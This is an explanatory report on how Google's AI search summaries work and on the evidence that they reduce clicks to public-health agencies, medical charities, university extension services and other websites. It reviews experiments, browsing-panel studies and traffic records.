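# AI search summaries and the displacement of public-health and university extension guidance

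## How generated search summaries work and whose guidance they appear above

AI search summaries are short answers that a search engine writes in response to a query and places on its results page, usually with links to the websites it drew on. The most widely seen is Google's AI Overview, launched in the United States in May 2024. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, record its spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave the latest count of its users as more than 2.5 billion a month. Other search engines have similar features, and the general name for their output is a generated summary.

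The ordinary results, the ranked and unpaid links that used to be the main part of the page, appear below the summary. For a question about a fever, a prescription or the safe way to can green beans, many of those links lead to bodies with a public duty to get the answer right: national health agencies, Britain's National Health Service (NHS), medical charities, government departments, and the extension services of American universities, which advise the public on farming, gardening and food. The summaries draw partly on these bodies' pages, but a reader who stops at the summary never opens them. Web analysts call a search that ends without a visit to any outside website a zero-click search. How much this matters depends on what the summary contains, and so on how Google's system builds it.

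### From question to answer

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted about 3,600 questions to Google in September 2026 to see what it returned. One question was whether a parent should call a doctor after her child has bumped their head.

Google generates summaries for only some searches. Its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) sets two conditions: the summary should add something beyond the ordinary results, and the system should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to withhold summaries on "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics" and on queries for which the web contains little good material, which it calls data voids. It may also withhold them on breaking news. These are aims, and Xu and colleagues point out that Google publishes neither the thresholds nor the list of topics behind them. Outsiders can only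 run many searches and measure the share that produce a summary, known as the activation rate. This rate varies widely with the type of query and is much higher for full questions than for keywords. Google does not seem to treat health in general as too sensitive, since nearly all the questions in the Agnoli sample, including the one about the bumped head, produced a summary.

Next the system fetches pages. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents a search has just retrieved, instead of relying only on its training. The model generates a set of queries related to what the parent typed and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may set off searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".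 For the bumped head, the extra searches might cover signs of concussion in toddlers, or when a fall calls for a trip to hospital. Because the material comes from several searches, a summary may cite pages other than those ranked beneath it, and a health agency with the top ordinary result may not appear in the summary. To be eligible, its page must be in Google's index and able to appear with a short text preview, and its site must not have opted out of the AI features, but meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee inclusion.

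A customized version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the text. In January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide, as it announced in *Just ask anything*. Language models are prone to "hallucination", confidently stating things that are false or that appear in no source. Google argues that the retrieval step generally prevents the kind of hallucination seen in other systems, because AI Overviews show only information that good web results support.

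Retrieval supplies the model with relevant pages, but the model can still make mistakes when it selects from them, compresses them or joins the pieces into new sentences. In the case of the bumped head, the summary said to keep the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages it cited and found that none contained that instruction.

Auditors call a statement ungrounded when the cited page does not support it. Google uses "grounding" as another name for the retrieval technique itself, so a summary can be grounded in Google's sense and still contain statements that are ungrounded in the auditors' sense. Grounding in the auditors' sense also differs from accuracy, because a summary can faithfully repeat a page that is wrong or out of date, or add something correct that none of its sources contain.

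In the Agnoli sample, health summaries averaged 283 words. Some cited nothing, and the rest came with links to eight or nine pages on average. That is more than most people would open from a page of ordinary search results, and checking a summary properly would mean opening several of them to find which page supports which sentence.

The summary appears above all the ordinary results, though advertisements sometimes sit higher. Google folds long summaries by default behind a "Show more" button, which the crawler that Xu and colleagues built had to press to capture the full text. A warning near the end of a 283-word answer may therefore be hidden unless the reader clicks the button. Readers can scroll past the summary but have no setting to switch it off, as the American nonprofit Common Sense Media noted in *Google Search*, a risk assessment for families.

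### Featured snippets, AI Mode and chatbots

Long before 2024, Google answered questions on its results page with featured snippets. A featured snippet is a passage copied from a single web page and displayed in a box near the top, with a link to that page. Like AI Overviews, snippets can save the reader a click, so zero-click searches predate generative AI. If a snippet about head injuries comes from the NHS, the NHS wrote and reviewed the text, and Google can change it only by cutting it off, sometimes at an awkward point. An AI Overview consists of new sentences that no clinician at the cited organizations has read, and responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign.

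AI Mode is a separate, conversational part of Google Search where users can ask follow-up questions and each answer takes account of the previous ones. It answers a far larger share of queries with generated text than AI Overviews do. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the two may use different models and techniques and can show different links for the same query. Research findings about one therefore do not necessarily apply to the other.

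AI Overviews and AI Mode are also becoming less distinct. Since the first half of 2026, users have been able to type a follow-up question directly under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. Google's *A new era for AI Search* says this feature is live worldwide on phones and desktops. By July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, was describing the two as one search experience. Common Sense Media observed that a search that includes a photograph, perhaps of a rash or a spotted tomato leaf, goes to AI Mode automatically. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to company figures from October 2026 that Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. A longer question often contains details that determine which advice is right, such as a child's age, how far she fell and whether she has been sick. A generated answer can respond to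 those details, while a leaflet written for everyone cannot, and this is the best reason to think that summaries might sometimes serve readers better than the pages they draw on.

Stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini app can also search the web and cite pages, but people who use them know they are asking a machine. AI Overviews appear to people who typed a query into the same search box they have used for twenty years. Although Google labels the Overviews, Xu and colleagues suspect that many of these people do not realize a machine wrote what they are reading.

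### The older standard for health and safety pages

Before Google put AI Overviews at the top of its results page, it already treated health and some other subjects differently from most, under the label "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. Before 2022 Google defined YMYL with a list of categories, including finance, news, civics, and health and safety. It then replaced the list with a definition based on potential harm. The trade publication Search Engine Land (2022) reported that the label now covers topics with a "high risk of harm" to people's health, financial stability or safety, or to the welfare of society. The people at risk may include someone other than the reader. A page on infant fever clearly meets that definition. On a fair reading, a page on home canning does too, because a wrong processing time can cause botulism. A page on when to prune roses does not, and much of what an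 extension service publishes falls somewhere between canning and pruning.

The definition appears in the search quality rater guidelines, a manual of 182 pages in its September 2025 edition. About 16,000 contractors, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, use the manual to score search results by hand. In a typical exercise, a rater compares two sets of results for one query, one from the current version of Google and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well each set answers the query. Raters apply stricter checks to YMYL topics (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining YMYL*).

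This manual is not the rulebook for ranking, though people who run health websites often treat it as one. Google (2023) has stated that the ratings "don't directly influence ranking", and in May 2026 John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for the company, repeated that the guidelines are not a guide for search ranking. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), which reported his remark, responded that they are still a guide to what Google wants to rank. Both statements can be true. A low score from one rater does not push a page down, but Google's engineers use the scores in bulk to judge whether a change to the ranking system has made results better or worse. Rijo adds that the scores also serve as training data. The manual therefore affects the ranking system over months but does not determine where a particular page ranks on a given day, so an agency cannot appeal to it when a supplement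 shop outranks its page.

As a result, the ordinary links tend to favor institutions. Agnoli and colleagues summarize earlier research as showing that Google ranks academic and government health pages above commercial ones. It is less clear how much of this preference carries over to the summaries above the links. Google claims "an even higher bar" for YMYL queries in AI Overviews, but the bar applies to the supporting information, which should come from reliable and trustworthy sources. Google does not commit to answering fewer health questions. It adds only that on many such queries the summary will tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they have read.

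The rater manual has changed little in response. *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reports that the September 2025 edition added examples of AI Overviews, but that these seemed to mirror the existing examples for featured snippets, and that the whole document grew by one page. In November 2026 Google published a set of ranking principles. According to *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026), one of them is that Google's systems are consistent across all types of results.

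A standard written for web pages is hard to apply consistently to summaries. A rater can check who wrote a page on head injuries, who reviewed it and when. A summary generated a second ago from eight pages has no author or review date of its own, so the rater can judge only its text and the quality of the pages behind it, and the text can be wrong even when those pages are good.

### The bodies underneath

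In this report, an authoritative source is a body with a public duty and a review process for the guidance it issues. National health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) qualify, as does the NHS, which runs a large public website on symptoms, conditions and medicines as well as hospitals and clinics. Medical charities publish guidance on particular diseases and often also run telephone helplines. Government sites cover benefits, taxes, licences and the law, where a mistake can cost a reader money.

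The US Congress set up the national extension system in 1914 to bring research from the land-grant universities (state universities founded with the help of federal land) to farmers and households. Federal, state and county governments share the cost. Specialists on campus write the publications, while agents in county offices answer questions and hold workshops. The University of Georgia's agricultural college, UGA CAES, describes the material as based on research "rather than opinion or promotion", with expert authors and studies that readers can look up.

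These bodies review their guidance in different ways, but much of that review is visible on the page. In *Section 7.2 Create (and follow) quality guidelines — and make them public*, the US government's Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) advises health websites to publish their editorial review policy and their policies on conflicts of interest and advertising. It also suggests that each page give the date of its last review, the names of the author and any expert reviewer, and the sources. NHS pages show the date of their last review and the date the next one is due. Readers who can't judge the medicine can use these details to judge the page, and formal checklists for health websites include them. Summaries tend to omit these details, so a reader may see a page's advice without learning that it was last reviewed four years ago.

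Even reviewed guidance can contain mistakes or go out of date. Agencies also tend to publish similar advice because they work from the same evidence. In its guide, however, Google urges site owners who want to appear in its AI features to offer "a unique point of view" and to avoid "commodity content" that anyone could have written. Public guidance on a child's fever is deliberately similar across agencies, and it would be alarming if each health service had its own view. Google does not suggest that its systems mark down official health pages for being alike, but its guide, which is addressed to websites of every kind, includes no advice for public bodies on this conflict.

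Most public-health agencies and university extension services sell no advertising, but they still want readers to visit their pages, even though a summary may contain the right advice. This is partly because a summary may lose context. A good page on head injury separates the signs that call for an ambulance from those that call for a doctor's appointment, and deliberately puts the urgent ones first. A summary may not preserve that order. It may also leave out warnings, particularly those that readers did not know to ask about. For example, someone who looks up a dose may not think to ask what else the drug reacts with.

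Local detail matters most for extension guidance. In its account of AI search, UGA CAES uses the example query "When should I fertilize blueberries in Georgia?" The AI Overview gave a schedule and cited the college among its sources. The right answer is different in Michigan, and even within Georgia a grower may need advice for a specific soil and variety. From an extension page, the grower can go on to find a soil test or the county agent's phone number.

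Legislators, trustees and donors want to know whether anyone uses what they fund, and website visits are among the easiest figures to collect. A grower who follows the Georgia schedule from the results page benefits from the college's work but isn't counted in its statistics. UGA CAES is optimistic and argues that summaries make dependable source material more important. That may well be right as a matter of public value, but it doesn't give the college a usage figure for its annual report.

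### Three meanings of displacement

People who say that AI summaries displace public guidance may mean that fewer people visit the official pages, that the summaries cite those pages less often than ordinary search results listed them, or that the advice reaching readers has changed. Each of these can happen without the others.

In the blueberry example, Georgia kept its citation and, if the model copied the schedule correctly, its advice reached the grower intact, so Georgia could have lost only the visit. If a summary on measles instead cites a commercial health publisher whose article follows the CDC's recommendations, the CDC loses both the visit and the credit, but the reader loses nothing that affects her health. By contrast, the parent in the bumped-head example received an instruction that none of the cited pages contained, however authoritative they were. Neither a traffic log nor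 a count of citations would have revealed this.

Each meaning also needs its own point of comparison. Visits should be compared with the number there would have been without the summaries. Last year's total is a poor substitute, because readers are also moving to chatbots and interest in a disease rises and falls with outbreaks. Pichai reported in July 2026 that AI features in Search send billions of clicks to websites every week, and Google says that people with AI Overviews visit a wider range of sites. Both could be true while the NHS loses readers, because if the same number of clicks is spread over more sites, the ones that used to appear at the top receive fewer.

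The natural comparison for a summary's citations is the ordinary results for the same query on the same day, although a link in a list and a link attached to a sentence differ in value to the linked site. The summary's advice has to be compared with the official page's advice, and then with the best current evidence, since a summary that departs from an outdated page may be an improvement.

Over time, the three may become linked. A charity that can no longer show that anyone reads its pages may stop updating them, and later summaries would then draw on older guidance or another publisher's. This is a prediction about how funders and managers will behave, and a fall in traffic alone does not establish it.

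## Experiments and browsing records: do people still click?

The simplest way to estimate how many visits a website loses to the summaries is to compare searches that produced a summary with searches that didn't. The best-known comparison is *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the same data.

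The data came from 900 US adults who let software record their web browsing in March 2025. The polling company Ipsos recruited them by postal address so that they would resemble the adult population. The panelists made 68,879 distinct Google searches. On April 10 and 11, the researchers ran the searches again, saved the results pages and noted which ones had an AI Overview. Then they checked what each panelist did after seeing the page.

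About 18% of the searches produced a summary. Panelists clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only about 1% of those visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. The last measure is loose because leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending the session.

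From the same data, Nolan (2025), in *Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web*, reported that government websites made up 6% of the links in summaries and 2% of the links in ordinary results. But hardly anyone clicks the links in summaries. On the crude assumption that clicks fall evenly across all the links of each kind, government sites would get about 30 clicks from 10,000 searches without a summary and about 22 from 10,000 searches with one, including 6 through the summary. Their larger share of summary links would not make up for the clicks lost from ordinary results.

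### Google's objection and Pew's answer

Google rejected the Pew findings, calling the methodology flawed and the set of queries "skewed". The company said it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in the total. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* reprints the statement in full.

Search Engine Journal added objections from outside Google, including that a sample of 900 people and some 66,000 queries is tiny next to the roughly 500 billion searches Google handles each month. This is a weak argument, because a sample's accuracy depends on its size and how the pollster chose it, and hardly at all on the size of the population. The sample is too small for precise estimates about small subgroups, though. For adults under 30, the margin of error was nearly 14 percentage points.

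The stronger objection is that panelists searched in March, but the results pages were collected in April. Google doesn't always show a summary for the same search, so some searches that had one in April had none in March, and vice versa. If these errors had nothing to do with who clicked, they would mix the two groups and make the difference in click rates look smaller than it was. The delay probably also lowered both measured click rates, because a March click on a link that had dropped off the page by April would count as a visit to an unrelated site.

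Aaron Smith of Pew told the BBC that Pew's findings were "broadly consistent with independent studies conducted by web analytics firms" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*). That is fair, but most of those firms also compared searches with and without summaries, or traffic before and after the feature arrived, so their studies could have the same weakness as Pew's.

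Searches with and without summaries differ to begin with, which weakens the comparison. A person who types "nhs app login" wants a website and will click, while a person who types "how long is chickenpox contagious" wants one line of text and might not have clicked even in the days of featured snippets. Google puts summaries mostly on the second kind of search. In the Pew data, as Nolan reported, they appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of questions beginning with words such as "what" or "why". Some of the gap in click rates, 8% with summaries and 15% without, might therefore have existed even if Google had shown no summaries.

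Chapekis and colleagues tried to adjust for this statistically. Their model accounts for query length, whether the query opens with a question word, whether it contains both a noun and a verb, and each panelist's general tendency to click. After adjustment, the odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary was present, although the gap was smaller for longer queries. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded, and they had no record of what each person wanted from the search. They say their data cannot show cause.

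### Hiding the summary at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of the summaries from differences in users and their questions. They built a Chrome extension that detects an AI Overview as the results page loads and, for a randomly chosen group of users, removes it and moves the other results up to fill the space. Because assignment was random, both groups had about the same proportion of questions about chickenpox, people in a hurry, and people who never click on results. The only systematic difference between the groups was whether the summary was visible.

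The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and have a browsing history that showed real activity, including visits to at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. The researchers excluded 19 people who worked as search raters for Google, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In total, 1,065 people took part for up to two weeks each between January 7 and February 10, 2026. Of these, 396 saw Google as usual, 374 saw it with the summaries hidden, and the extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

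Those two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of the searches triggered a summary, visible or hidden. On these searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search. People whose summary was hidden made 0.61. The reduction that Agarwal and Sen report takes the page without a summary as its starting point:

(0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61 ≈ 38%

Hiding the summaries raised clicks by about 60%. The share of searches that ended without an outside click rose from 54% with the summary hidden to 72% with it showing, an increase of 18 percentage points, or 33%. A June 2026 revision changed these results very little. Agarwal and Sen now estimate that showing summaries reduces clicks by 39.8% and increases zero-click searches by 34.5%.

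The other 58% of searches served as a check. These searches would not have triggered a summary, so the extension had no summary to hide and the groups should have clicked at similar rates. They did, averaging 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance.

These numbers also show how much the "different queries" objection matters. Among people whose summaries were hidden, searches that would have had one drew 0.61 clicks and all other searches drew 0.66, so the queries do differ, but not by much. Comparing the control group's searches with and without summaries, as Pew did with its own records, gives 0.38 clicks against 0.63, a shortfall of 40%. The randomized comparison gives 38%. The objection to Pew's method is right in principle, but in this sample the method would have given almost the same result. Treating Pew's exact figures as measured effects is still unwise,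 because they come from an earlier version of the feature and Pew's click rates are far lower overall. The rates are lower partly because Pew's researchers looked only at the next page a person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click that followed a search.

Google's claim about its total traffic could hold even if clicks per search fell, provided summaries led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign of this. The control group averaged 98 searches over two weeks, and the group without summaries made about five fewer, a difference well within the range of chance. Two weeks is too short to rule out a slower change in habits, and Google has years of records that outsiders don't have. Participants in the control group made about 51 outside clicks each during the experiment, and those whose summaries were hidden made between seven and eight more on the affected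 searches. By that estimate, AI Overviews removed about 13% of the outside clicks these people would otherwise have made.

### Which clicks disappear

Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the top few links. When the summary was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time, the first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search with the summary showing and 0.23 with it hidden. The second and third results had the next largest differences, and lower links lost fewer clicks because they get fewer to begin with. Since official health pages tend to rank high, they may lose more clicks than the average website. This is an inference from two separate findings, and Agarwal and Sen did not break their results down by type of site.

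Summaries that appeared further down the page made no difference to clicks, which averaged 0.68 per search with the summary and 0.69 without. Google decides where each summary goes and may place them lower on searches where people were going to click anyway, so this result doesn't show that moving every summary down would restore the lost traffic. Agarwal and Sen warn that only an experiment that varied the position could settle whether it would.

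PPC Land reports that in the June revision, hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks to searches for information, which made up 71% of the sample. The effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most questions to a health agency or a county extension office are requests for information.

The summaries reduced clicks more among older participants. Hiding the summaries added about 0.18 clicks per search for people up to the median age of 37, and about 0.32 for people above it. The older group was mostly middle-aged, so the result is limited evidence about people in their seventies. The summaries also reduced clicks more among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools. Those who said they trusted AI information did not differ clearly from the rest.

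Links inside the summaries recovered few of the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen estimate that these links received about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figures imply a similar share, roughly one in nine clicks on pages with a summary.

### Whether readers gained anything

Google has argued that the number of clicks is the wrong measure. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* describes a blog post in which the company said that total clicks from search to websites had held steady year over year, and that more of them were "quality clicks", meaning that the user doesn't immediately go back. On this view, the summaries remove visits in which someone opens a page, sees that it's no use and leaves.

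The June revision tested the claim that the summaries mainly filter out pointless visits. If they did, the group without summaries should have had more of these visits. But the groups did not differ meaningfully on any of the three measures PPC Land lists: whether people used the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed.

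In a survey at the end of the two weeks, participants with and without summaries both rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic without measurably improving search. People with summaries did not report finding searching easier, which counts against the argument that getting the same result with fewer clicks is itself an improvement.

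The satisfaction result has little bearing on health searches. The survey asked about Google in general, after two weeks in which most searches had no summary in either group. More importantly, people can only be dissatisfied with an error they notice. A parent who wrongly reads that she must keep a child with a bumped head awake may follow the advice and still rate the search highly.

The extension sent the third group to AI Mode for every search. Results from this group point the same way but are much weaker evidence. These participants made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. The true gap may be wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search. Satisfaction fell from about 4 to 2.9. However, many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found tools to get around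 it, and those who stayed presumably minded AI Mode least, so the comparison was no longer properly randomized. The setup was also artificial, because participants had to use AI Mode even to find a login page, while people who choose it use it for questions that suit it.

### Wikipedia's traffic

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the summaries' effect on a particular website, which experiments on individual users cannot do. It uses Wikipedia, which publishes traffic figures for every article in every language. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States months before most other countries, so for part of 2024 readers of English Wikipedia were much more likely to see them than readers of other editions. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in traffic to the English articles, subtracts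 the change for the same articles in another language, and attributes the remainder to the summaries.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated a traffic loss of about 15% in their April 2026 draft, a figure other researchers have cited, but lowered it to about 5% in their October 2026 revision. The revision uses different data and languages, but the main reason for caution was already present in the April figures. After Google began showing summaries in March 2024, the average English article in the April sample fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. The same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese fell from about 153 views a day to 133, a loss of about 20. The 15% estimate comes from subtracting the second loss from the first in views rather than percentages, which leaves a loss of about 220 views a day per English article, or 15% of its earlier traffic.

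English articles lost about 17% of their traffic, but the other editions also lost between 13% and 14% of theirs, in countries where AI Overviews had not yet launched. Something else was therefore reducing traffic everywhere. Because English articles had nearly ten times as many readers, the same percentage decline meant far more lost views, and the first method attributed nearly all of that larger loss to the summaries. The April draft's checks included a proportional estimate, which was only 3.5%.

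The October version counts only visits from search and measures all changes as proportions. It follows about half a million articles from December 2023 to December 2024 and compares English with German and French, because AI Overviews had not reached Germany or France by then. Search visits to English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German versions and 4.8% relative to the French.

Both versions assume parallel trends, meaning that without the summaries, traffic to the English articles would have moved in step with traffic to the others. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe 2024 without the summaries. If chatbots spread faster among English speakers that year, for example, the method would wrongly attribute their effect to Google's summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did check whether traffic to the different editions moved together before the launch. They found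 no steady drift apart in the preceding five months, and no false effect when they pretended that the launch had come two months early.

Some individual months did show deviations, so the researchers also calculated how far the assumption could fail before the result disappeared. The estimated loss holds if the editions drift apart each month by up to 40% (for German) or 35% (for French) of the largest monthly swing before the launch. The researchers consider this robust because such drift could build up over eight months. However, drift as large as that swing, if it continued in one direction, would be enough to explain the whole effect. The evidence for a loss is decent, but its exact size is uncertain.

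The 5% fall in search visits to Wikipedia is compatible with the 38% loss of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The 38% applies only to searches that trigger a summary, while the 5% is an average over all search visits to the English edition, including those from countries without summaries. If 18% of searches had a summary, as in the Pew panel of March 2025, and those searches lost 38% of their clicks, the overall loss would be about 7%. Summaries were less common in 2024 and Wikipedia's readers are worldwide, so one would expect a loss of about 5%.

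### A gain for Reddit

AI summaries do not seem to hurt every site. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) examines Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of communities. Google's AI Overviews can draw on Reddit's general-audience communities but not its adult ones, although both appear in ordinary search results. After AI Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general-audience communities rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. The rise was more than twice as large in communities devoted to opinions and personal experience as in those devoted to facts.

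Zhang and colleagues count comments rather than visits, and a site can gain commenters while losing readers who only wanted an answer. Their comparison also assumes that nothing else favored the general communities over the adult ones at the time. Their explanation is still plausible. A summary can state how long chickenpox is contagious, but it can't replace forty parents describing what the week was like, and it may lead people to that discussion. Most official guidance offers facts rather than personal experience. Even the gain for discussions of personal experience largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode.

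Stand-alone chatbots may affect browsing differently. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who started using them went on to visit more distinct websites, but the study does not cover summaries on a results page.

### How far the results apply to health and government pages

None of these studies gives a separate figure for health questions or measures the loss of clicks to government sites. The closest evidence is in the April draft of the Wikipedia study, which breaks down losses by topic. Articles on science and technology, the group in which Wikipedia places medicine, had the smallest percentage loss, at 7.4%, and articles on culture had the largest, at 19.6%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that people who look up a celebrity are content with a sentence or two, while people with a technical question still want the detail. But these percentages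 were calculated by subtracting one view count from another, the same method that inflated the overall figure, so the ranking of topics is more useful than the percentages.

The experiment covers Americans who take part in paid studies and use Chrome on desktop computers. It leaves out phones. On a phone, Chapekis and colleagues note, a summary may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", which could make users even less likely to visit the source.

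For health, the share of searches with a summary matters as much as the clicks lost on each one. Wikipedia's 5% and the 13% per participant are low because most searches in those samples had no summary, whereas nearly all the health questions in the Agnoli sample did. If people with health questions behave like Agarwal and Sen's participants, a site that depends on such questions could lose much closer to 38% of its clicks from search. But they may behave differently. A worried parent has more reason to open the source than someone looking up trivia, while an older patient may be less likely to, judging by the age result. The same experiment limited to health searches would answer the question.

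Until somebody runs an experiment on official sites, the evidence comes from the sites' own traffic records, which cannot separate the effect of the summaries from everything else that changed. Not all of these records show a collapse. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* reports that, across a large group of US federal websites, the share of visits from ordinary Google results fell from 46.4% in one calendar year to 44.1% in the next.

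## Traffic reported by health charities, health publishers and governments

British health charities report much larger losses of traffic than the US federal websites. McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, collected accounts from six charities for Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism. Blood Cancer UK gave the most detailed account. Views of its leukemia page fell by 53%, and views of its page on MGUS, a usually harmless blood abnormality that can lead to the cancer myeloma, fell by 45%. Views fell by 32% for myeloma, 28% for lymphoma, 20% for the pages on AML and MDS (an acute leukemia and a related group of disorders) and 17% for MPN (a group of slow-growing blood cancers). Views of its general information hub stayed fairly stable, and views of its online forum rose by 86%. McPhee gives no dates for these figures, though the other charities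 were describing the previous 12 months.

Kate Keightley, an associate director at Blood Cancer UK, thinks the losses are concentrated in the narrow, factual searches that AI Overviews answer directly. Her view fits the contrast between the disease pages and the hub, but it fits the differences among the disease pages less well. The page on leukemia, one of the broadest subjects, lost the most, while the more specialized AML and MPN pages lost the least. The charity gave percentages without numbers of views, so outsiders can't work out how much of its total audience it lost.

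The Brain Tumour Charity told McPhee that its web traffic had dropped by about 27%, but donations stayed fairly constant. Its website officer, Russ Peach, said the losses were mostly on support and information pages that people find through search, while fundraising depends on campaigns.

Save the Children reported fewer clicks and fewer impressions (appearances of its links on search results pages) in July 2026 than in July 2025. An AI summary can reduce clicks, but a link below it normally still counts as an impression. The fall in impressions means that people searched less for the charity's subjects, Google showed its pages less often, or Google changed how it counts impressions. AI summaries therefore probably don't explain all of the charity's lost clicks.

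AI Overviews arrived in Britain in August 2024, so they were already in use in the starting year of all these comparisons. They can explain a fall between 2025 and 2026 only if they appeared on more searches or took more clicks from each search. Both are plausible. PPC Land (2026) reports that the search-software company Ahrefs estimated the top-ranked page's loss of clicks at 34.5% in an analysis published in April 2025 and at 58% in data from December 2025.

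Torchbox, a digital agency that works for health charities, has records from before the British launch. *How AI is reshaping search for health charities*, by Mackereth and Foong, charts the click-through rates of ten clients from April 2024 to June 2025. Several of the rates drop visibly after August 2024. A click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, so it can fall because a summary that cites many sources creates extra impressions. But the average number of clicks also fell, as did clicks on the free advertisements that charities get through Google Ad Grants. The fall in advertisement clicks suggests that the summaries were not the only cause, since the experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored results.

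Search traffic has also fallen outside the health sector. *The Impact of AI Overviews in the Cultural Sector* (Downs and Cohen, 2026) compared search traffic to 100 British cultural organizations in January to July 2026 with the same months of 2025. The total fell by 18%, and 79 of the 100 lost traffic.

### Health publishers and the wider web

Healthline, a commercial health site, had 48% fewer UK readers in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Ipsos audience figures. *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that this was the steepest fall among major UK news websites that month. Nearly all of these sites were shrinking. The 20 largest lost 26% of their traffic in a year, also according to Ipsos (*British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year*, TechCentral.ie, 2026). Healthline's percentage loss was nearly twice that, although its figure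 is for readers and the other is for visits.

Greater exposure to summaries may explain some of the difference. The search-data company Sistrix estimated that AI Overviews appeared on 72% of the results pages where news brands' health articles ranked, against 47% for technology and 5% for football. The health estimate is based on only three brands, as Tobitt notes, whose figures ranged from 59% for the Daily Mail to 87% for The Sun.

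Advertising records show a similar gap. Index Exchange, a company that runs auctions for advertising space, examined 1,200 publishers across 2025. PPC Land reports that ad requests, which web pages send when they have a space to fill, fell by 40% to 50% for health and nutrition sites and by 7% for news. Ad requests are only a rough measure of page views, because publishers can also change the number of ads on a page. The publisher Ziff Davis wrote off $54.8 million against its health media business as advertising revenue fell by 6%.

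Smaller sites seem to have lost a larger share of their search traffic. Chartbeat, which supplies analytics software to publishers, found that search visits fell over two years by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at sites with more than 100,000 (Axios, *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, 2026). Most of Chartbeat's clients are not charities, but many charities' sites are small by this measure.

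Websites that have lost a large share of their readers are more likely to make the news, so it helps to look at broader samples. Graphite's *Debunking The Myth That Search Is Dying* covers more than 40,000 of the largest US sites. Visits to these sites from search engines fell by only 2.5% between February–December 2024 and January–November 2025. This is consistent with Google's claim in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks have held steady.

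Although the total change was small, the ten biggest sites gained search visits, while those ranked between 100th and 10,000th lost the most. Health was one of four categories in which visits fell by more than 10%. Most of the 2024 baseline period came after AI Overviews launched in the United States in May, so the comparison leaves out any immediate loss.

Graphite used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb and checked them against eight sites' own records. The median correlation was 0.86, so the estimated and actual figures usually rose and fell together. The size of the decline could still be wrong, because estimates that understated every fall by half could correlate just as well. Ethan Smith, who wrote the study and runs Graphite, discloses that his company sells search marketing and has a financial interest in showing that search is healthy. The health figure is more persuasive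 because it runs against his argument.

### Government sites and the NHS

The design team at Britain's Department for Education noticed over a few months that several of the department's services were getting more impressions from AI-mediated search while visits to their pages "flattened or dipped". The department's account, *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026), contains no numbers and attributes the change to Microsoft Copilot and other assistants as well as to AI Overviews.

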